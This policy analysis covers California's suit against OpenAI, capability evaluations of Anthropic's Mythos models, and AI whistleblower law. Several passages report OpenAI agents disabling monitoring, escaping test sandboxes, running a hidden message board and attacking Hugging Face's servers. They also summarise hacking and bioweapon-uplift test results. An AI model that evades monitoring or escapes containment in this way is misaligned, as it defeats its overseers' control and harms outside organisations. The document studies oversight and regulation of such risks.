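SB 53 has other duties that the state might have used. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to the group, OpenAI did not appear to have added the required safeguards against misalignment before releasing a model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. In September, the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).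 Both complaints are about released models, so they would not by themselves establish that OpenAI ran its internal tests recklessly.

A more practical reason is that SB 53 offers the state only penalties, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order OpenAI to change its tests. SB 53 could still support the case, since violating it could make a business practice unlawful under that law. The October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring may be relevant. Those agents were in internal use, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception would be hard to apply. The state would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

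### What a court could order

Two of the remedies Bonta wants, an injunction and abatement, could change how OpenAI tests its models. An injunction is an order to do or stop doing something, and abatement is an order to remove a nuisance, sometimes at the defendant's expense. The two would overlap heavily in this case.

A useful order would have to be specific. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor the written reasoning of agents in every hacking test, stop a test whenever an agent leaves its sandbox, and report each escape to the attorney general. Such an order would give California some of the powers that legislators left out of SB 53, but only over one company. General promises have already proved insufficient. In October 2025, after investigating OpenAI's plans to restructure, Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's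 *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)), but the breach happened less than nine months later.

Courts may refuse an injunction when a defendant is unlikely to repeat its conduct, so OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem. The alleged 80 losses of control make that argument harder. Judges may also lack the expertise to set technical requirements, since they do not normally design test environments for AI agents. A court could appoint an outside expert to check compliance, or the two sides could negotiate the technical details in a settlement. Either would probably produce better rules than a judge working alone.

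Restitution would do less for safety. Smalley describes it as restoring money that people and organisations lost, while Boone reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally covers money that the defendant obtained from the victims. A misled subscriber might get a refund, but Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering its repair costs, because it did not pay that money to OpenAI. Taking away profits could cost OpenAI much more, if the state can identify which profits came from inadequate testing.

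### How large the penalties could be

Smalley reports that the state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the penalty is $200,000, or $400,000 if both OpenAI entities are liable. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $200,000 in about two minutes.

The total depends mostly on what a judge counts as a violation. The table shows the maximum penalty against a single defendant, with the EU fine based on an illustrative turnover of $50 billion.

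| Law | What counts | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | 80 losses of control | 80 × $2,500 | $200,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law | 100 organisations that OpenAI notified | 100 × $2,500 | $250,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law | One million customers who saw a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 1,000,000 × $2,500 | $2.5 billion |
| SB 53 | One violation | 1 × $1 million | $1 million |
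| SB 53 | 80 violations (hypothetical) | 80 × $1 million | $80 million |
| EU AI Act | Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

In a deception case, a court could realistically count violations by statement or by customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a violation and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. If the state proved 600,000 violations by OpenAI and a judge imposed the full $2,500 for each, the total would equal the EU fine in the table.

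This gives the state an odd incentive to focus on the less dangerous conduct, because misleading customers about losing control of agents could bring a penalty thousands of times larger than losing control of them. Judges can reduce the difference, since they set the amount per violation and must consider factors such as the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's wealth. The EU calculation is simpler because it starts from the company's size.

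### Cases in other states

Florida used general laws against OpenAI before California did. On 1 June 2026 it sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants a court to stop what it considers deceptive practices and a public nuisance, and to hold Altman personally liable. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

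By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Boone. They allege that the chatbot hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide or violence. Those cases concern a product on sale and its users, whereas the victims in California's case include organisations that had no part in OpenAI's tests, and the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. A Florida ruling that a chatbot is a public nuisance might encourage Bonta, but it would not bind a California judge or settle whether an internal experiment can be a public nuisance.

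## Evaluation results as alerts and the Claude Mythos models

California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator can learn of a risk much earlier from a test result, before anyone outside the company has used the model. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, largely because of its hacking abilities. US and British government bodies had the model within two weeks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still waiting for it in July and had received a successor model by September.

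### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm if misused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the abilities and risks of Mythos Preview, describes one such test on Firefox 147, an old version of the web browser with security flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. The testers gave Mythos Preview 50 types of crash that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser. Mythos Preview had to turn a crash into a working attack that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which code on a web page should never be able to do.

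The model worked in a closed container with testing software and the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The container lacked the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, so a successful attack there would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. The prompt for each run named one type of crash as a starting point, and each type had five runs, for a total of 250. A run scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 if the model could execute arbitrary code.

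Tools and prompting can change a score considerably, because a model that refuses a request or lacks a tool may look less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore also used a version of the model without safeguards in its biology tests. It gave the model search and research tools, improved the prompts after failures, and reported the highest score any version achieved.

The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Most describe what a model could help someone do, so staff have to judge whether a set of scores meets that description. In the system card, Anthropic applies thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and to models' autonomy, but not to hacking. It states that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so a regulator who had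 read the policy beforehand could not have predicted the decision.

### What the hacking tests found

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, had produced a working attack on the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It also reproduced known flaws in open-source software in 83 percent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6. It solved each of 35 hacking puzzles in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers those puzzles informative, since a test that a model always passes cannot show how much further its abilities go.

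The most worrying finding was that Mythos Preview, with little human help, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

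AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network. Many hospitals and town councils probably have such systems. This finding is a useful alert for a regulator because it describes a specific danger and its limits.

Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Monitoring software looked for prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and for riskier kinds of legitimate work, but it did not block anything because the organisations needed to find and test real flaws.

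In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, while only a small approved group could use Claude Mythos 5. The company kept this arrangement for later versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos. The April restriction thus lasted about two months in its original form. No regulator ordered it or needed to approve its end.

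### How governments learned of the results and got access

The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before its limited release. By 19 April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and British officials had access through AISI. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly testing it too.

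The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, received a briefing on the model but not access to it. Axios reported on 21 April that the agency was not among the more than 40 companies and organisations with access. CISA had full access by June, but the White House had still not set clear rules for how it should use the model, according to Defense One (2026). An agency can therefore know about a danger for two months before it can look for the flaws in its own systems.

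| Authority | Access publicly reported | Time since announcement | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 19 April 2026 | 12 days | Mythos Preview |
| AISI | 19 April 2026 | 12 days | Mythos Preview |
| CAISI | 21 April 2026 | 14 days | Mythos Preview |
| CISA | June 2026 | About two months | Mythos Preview |
| ENISA | 10 September 2026 | 156 days | Mythos 5 |

These are the dates of the reports, but some authorities had access earlier. Anthropic says that government organisations, which it does not name, were among the outside groups that tested the model for its risk assessment.

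The European Commission could not check the published results. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said the Office's analysis had nevertheless found "significant capabilities". Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

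The Commission had to press for access mainly because it had no power to demand it until August. Its spokesman, Regnier, said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access after that if needed. AISI had no such power either, but it had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023 and already worked with Anthropic. A good working relationship can evidently give a government access to a model before it has the legal power to demand it, but the developer can end that relationship.

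OpenAI used the opportunity to offer the Commission access in May to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's discussions with the EU, wrote to the Commission with the offer and said the company wanted to help protect European institutions, utilities and infrastructure. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* identifies the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber and reports that OpenAI was also sharing it with businesses and governments.

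The offer was probably useful for European defenders and good publicity for OpenAI, but it did not help the Commission check whether Anthropic's account of Mythos was accurate. If developers choose what to share, a regulator may learn most about the companies most eager to cooperate, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous models.

The US government also had influence over the outcome. When Commission officials prepared to visit Anthropic in San Francisco in late May, one person familiar with the plans said EU access would likely need US government approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. At the start of June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according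 to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

Later that month the US government required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by the time Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee on 14 July (IAPP, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models when it received Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

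The AI Office can now demand access for an evaluation under Article 92, but that does not remove the conflict with US law. If the US government banned foreign access again, a developer might have to choose between paying an EU fine and breaking US rules.

### The biology threshold and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help better-equipped attackers, such as teams with expert members, create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

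In April, Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied strong safeguards anyway. It was more confident that the model had not reached CB-2. In one trial, people with biology doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Their plans all had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones.

The system card also shows how much the conclusion depends on interpretation of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already give such teams significant help, because they make the teams generally more productive. Anthropic rejected that reading because it did not match the danger the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Its interpretation is reasonable, since a search engine also makes scientists more productive.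 But Anthropic interpreted its own threshold after seeing the results, and no outside body had to agree.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that its latest models met CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on two research scenarios, one of which concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

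Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have. He also doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His question about the number is a good one for a regulator to ask, because the estimated time saving almost doubled while feasibility stayed low. Without a rule for combining the two, one developer could treat the same results as reassuring and another as a warning.

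### What a laboratory trial can show

Most of these tests end with a written answer or a computer program, but making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted practical tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

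In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from a moderate disadvantage to more than double the chance of success.

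The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on a biology test does not automatically make a beginner who uses it competent in a laboratory. Regulators therefore have reason to be sceptical when a developer or critic infers a real-world danger from test scores alone. The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

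The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot show that later models are equally unhelpful. They published their results in February 2026, when the models they had tested were more than half a year old. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally that month. A newer model might give better advice, notice a mistake in a photograph or guide a novice through each step. The trial is also more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2, because its participants were novices without laboratory experience, who differ greatly from expert teams.

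Repeating such a trial for every new model would be slow and expensive. Regulators could instead ask for a trial at regular intervals, use faster tests in between, and check whether the faster tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

### Which results developers must share

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and keep documentation of the results, which the AI Office can request. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must normally also send the Office a report on a model by the time they put it on the EU market. The report must include the evaluation results and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

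Anthropic has signed the Code, but it supplied Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American companies, so it is debatable whether the model was put on the EU market. The duty to report results may therefore be least certain for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face case raised a similar problem, except that Anthropic published its results voluntarily.

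California's SB 53 is clearer on this point. Large frontier developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law generally treats supplying a model to other companies as deployment, so a limited release like that of Mythos Preview probably counts. But the state receives only the summary, not the underlying data.

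AISI and CAISI get evaluation results through voluntary agreements with developers. They may learn more this way than the law would entitle them to, since their staff can test models themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how deeper access made government testing more effective, but neither body can require developers to grant that access.

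### Who sets the threshold and who may test

Under both the EU's Code and SB 53, developers write their own thresholds. The argument for this is that they understand their models best and can adapt quickly. If a legislator had made the 35 hacking puzzles an official test in 2024, the test could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The argument against letting developers set thresholds is that they have a financial interest in the outcome, because they lose money when a model crosses a threshold and they have to delay release or add safeguards. They also decide what the wording of the thresholds means, as Anthropic did with "significant help".

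A reasonable compromise would let the developer write the first draft of the threshold, but require it to tell the regulator before testing which results would cross it. The developer could still revise these criteria if the test turned out to be flawed, but would have to explain why. The regulator could also compare developers' thresholds and challenge one that was much weaker than the others.

The choice of who runs the tests raises a similar conflict of interest. The AI Office's work on outside evaluators is based on Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, which concerns assessing and reducing systemic risks. In July 2026 the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free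 from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants generally liked the proposal but had questions about how to score financial and managerial independence. Both are difficult to judge because developers often pay for outside tests, and an evaluator who depends on that income might hesitate to publish unfavourable results.

The Office is also considering embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines them as independent outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could follow a model during training and see incident records as well as test scores. In a case like Mythos Preview, they could perhaps have warned the Office weeks before the announcement, because Anthropic had been using the model internally since 24 February.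 Their contract or the law would determine whether they were allowed to give such a warning.

Working inside a company for months could also make evaluators less independent, so the Office is asking whether they should rotate and observe a waiting period between jobs. Other open questions are whether evaluators could see internal-only models, what they could publish, and how long a developer could delay a report. A workshop in January 2027 will cover these questions. The right to publish is especially important because an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to disclose findings is of limited use as a source of alerts, even with full access.

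### How to treat a negative result

In April, Mythos Preview failed a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The caution was justified, as a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts by mid-May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version also completed the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as before.

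Testing a model only a few times can also be misleading. If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt, it has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row. A tester who saw ten failures could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability, while an attacker could keep trying. Results also depend on how much computing is allowed per attempt. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and expected further gains beyond it.

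Negative results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that models' hacking capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, capabilities would grow almost sixfold in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even this faster trend, although it was unclear whether this was a single jump.

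A regulator should therefore treat a negative result as evidence about one version of a model under particular conditions. It should ask which tools the model had, how many attempts the testers made, whether they removed the safeguards, and whether scores were still rising when the test ended. It should also ask for a new test after a major update. A regulator can reasonably expect a developer to explain why its test would probably have detected the danger, but not to prove that the model could never do something dangerous, since no test can prove that.

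## Warnings from employees at OpenAI and the laws that followed

Employees can tell a regulator how a developer ran its tests, which a published score does not reveal. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. There is no public sign that either employee told a regulator. Anyone considering this needs to know what the law protects. The rules written specifically for AI companies were heavily influenced by disputes at OpenAI in 2024.

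### Exit agreements, an open letter and a complaint

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that people who refused would lose all their equity in the company. Those who signed could not tell anyone about the agreement, as Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story. Nobody had asked a regulator to intervene, and the law would have given Kokotajlo little help.

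In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after those routes had failed. Their main legal point was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Lawmakers later accepted this point to some extent, and SB 53 and a proposed federal law both protect some warnings about lawful conduct.

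Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection law. The complaint, which became public in July 2024, alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving certain information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to obtain all such agreements from OpenAI, make the company tell current and former staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC usually investigates in private, and no penalty over the agreements has become public.

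The complaint had a firmer legal basis than the letter because it relied on an existing rule. But that rule concerns access to the SEC, so the agency could have punished OpenAI for the wording of its contracts without examining whether its models were dangerous.

### What SB 53 gives employees

The employee protections in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to face the law's fines. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and exclude contractors and board members. A researcher who tests whether models can help build weapons clearly qualifies, unlike a recruiter. An engineer who maintains the servers used for those tests may or may not qualify.

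To be protected under SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), or that the developer has broken SB 53. The law therefore also protects an employee whose belief was reasonable but turns out to be wrong.

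Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers, or Cal OES, even though developers send Cal OES their incident reports.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and reports need only be made in good faith. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law overall but counts its protection of internal reporting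 and its requirement that companies tell employees about their rights as progress.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. While the case continues, a judge can issue a temporary order against the retaliation, which stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The judge can also make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. But SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, so the employee has to bring the case.

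This burden of proof matters because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because disputes about consumer products and child safety rarely involve a catastrophic risk.

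The law would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem too. Under SB 53, a developer can no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general. But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and the law does not protect public warnings.

SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which also covers employees outside safety roles. That law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. A recruiter is therefore protected when reporting that a developer is ignoring its own published safety framework, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

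### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts reports of possible violations of the AI Act from people who work with developers, and the European Commission promises to keep the reports confidential. Legal protection matters as well, because an employee's boss may still guess who sent a report.

That protection comes from Article 87 of the Act, which applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports about the Act. The directive is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, whatever their role. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can go to an authority without first complaining to their employer. The directive can also protect people who go to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent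 danger. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove it had another reason, and a contract cannot remove these rights.

The directive covers only reports of actual or likely breaches of EU law, whereas SB 53 also covers some dangers that break no law. The difference may be small for models with systemic risk, because their developers must assess and reduce those risks. It could matter more for models that a company never intends to sell, since it is unclear whether the Act covers them.

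Location is a bigger limitation, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work outside the EU. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an OpenAI employee in Dublin could rely on Irish law. A colleague in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but probably could not use European law to regain a job in California.

The directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. The AI Act sets no comparable deadline for the AI Office, but the Office must respond to a qualified alert from the scientific panel within two weeks. An engineer with first-hand evidence might therefore get a faster decision by persuading the panel to send an alert, though 31 of its members would have to agree.

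### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

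The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not act, according to congress.wiki. Remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay, and companies could not make employees waive their rights in a contract.

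The last provision addresses the kind of agreement OpenAI used in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill and reports that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee in support.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. This gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors, whereas the original bill could leave out evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They also want the protections to cover reports about violations of state AI laws, which matters because most US rules for frontier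 developers are state laws. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### A report to California before the breach

OpenAI staff had seen specific warning signs as well as general weaknesses in monitoring. Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that an internal team noticed the agents' message board and internet access in late May, about a month before the first security alert. Suppose a member of that team had described all this to California's attorney general on 1 June, 40 days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

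The engineer would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53 if the job was to monitor models or keep them contained. An engineer who maintained the software that the agents had turned into a message board might not be covered, despite being best placed to see how the agents were using it.

The engineer would also need a protected reason for the report. Danger to the public is the obvious reason, but relying on it would be risky. Agents with strong hacking skills had left a closed environment, and it was reasonable to fear that they could cause serious damage elsewhere. But they had mostly been exchanging notes and files, and the engineer would have to connect this with a foreseeable catastrophe. The engineer would risk losing their job without knowing whether a court would accept that argument. The argument would have been much stronger by 5 July, when responders discovered that agents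 had administrator-level control of an internal service.

A suspected violation of SB 53 would be a safer basis for the engineer's report. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework violates the law, and the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. The engineer would not need to estimate casualties if they reasonably believed that OpenAI was not doing monitoring it had promised. The general whistleblower law would also protect colleagues in other jobs who reported the same thing.

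| Who reports, and what | To whom | Protection in California | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, a catastrophic danger | Attorney general | Yes, if the belief was reasonable | None |
| Covered employee, a catastrophic danger | Cal OES | Not under SB 53's employee section | None |
| Any employee, a suspected violation of SB 53 | Attorney general or Cal OES | Yes, if the belief was reasonable | None |
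| Covered employee, a catastrophic danger | The company's anonymous channel | Yes, if the belief was reasonable | The company must report monthly on its investigation |
| Contractor, a catastrophic danger | Attorney general | Not under SB 53 | None |
| Covered employee, a catastrophic danger | A journalist or outside researcher | Not under SB 53 | None |

The two employees who emailed executives had chosen recipients that SB 53 allows. If they worked in safety roles and reasonably believed that there was a catastrophic danger or a violation, OpenAI could not lawfully punish them for the emails. But the law did not require the executives to change the tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report in which the employees said that no additional security measures followed. If they had used the anonymous channel, the company would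 have had to update them monthly, but it could have told them only that the tests would continue.

The state would not have had to investigate either. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed, but SB 53 does not require the office to follow up on any of them. Cal OES can ignore reports that do not come from developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta did subpoena OpenAI, 71 days after the company disclosed the breach. At that pace, a report on 1 June would have led to a subpoena on 11 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face began. A phone call to OpenAI's lawyers in June might have done more good by prompting someone to connect the message board with the later alerts.

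An employee in Dublin would have been in a weaker position that June, because the Whistleblower Directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August, the same day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

### The dismissals after the breach

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI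 fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it gave to NPR, the company says it does not fire people for raising concerns. The public statements do not establish which side is right.

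SB 53 might not help even if Korbak's account is accurate, because the law does not protect reports that covered employees make to METR. Korbak would need to show that a protected report, such as one to a manager about a catastrophic danger, contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence for its own explanation, which would be harder to provide if it had not put its reason in writing. Leaving out evaluators such as METR is a significant gap, because regulators depend on outside evaluators, who depend on employees to explain what the records mean.

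*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since outside researchers exposed the German wiki and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems. But neither could have known about the warnings inside OpenAI.

### Were the protections narrowed too far?

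SB 53 originally covered contractors as well as employees, according to a summer 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Between 2 and 5 September, amendments restricted the protections to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report. Winshell notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. The expert group that Governor Newsom had appointed also recommended protecting contractors. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, could not recall the details of the changes when Winshell asked about them.

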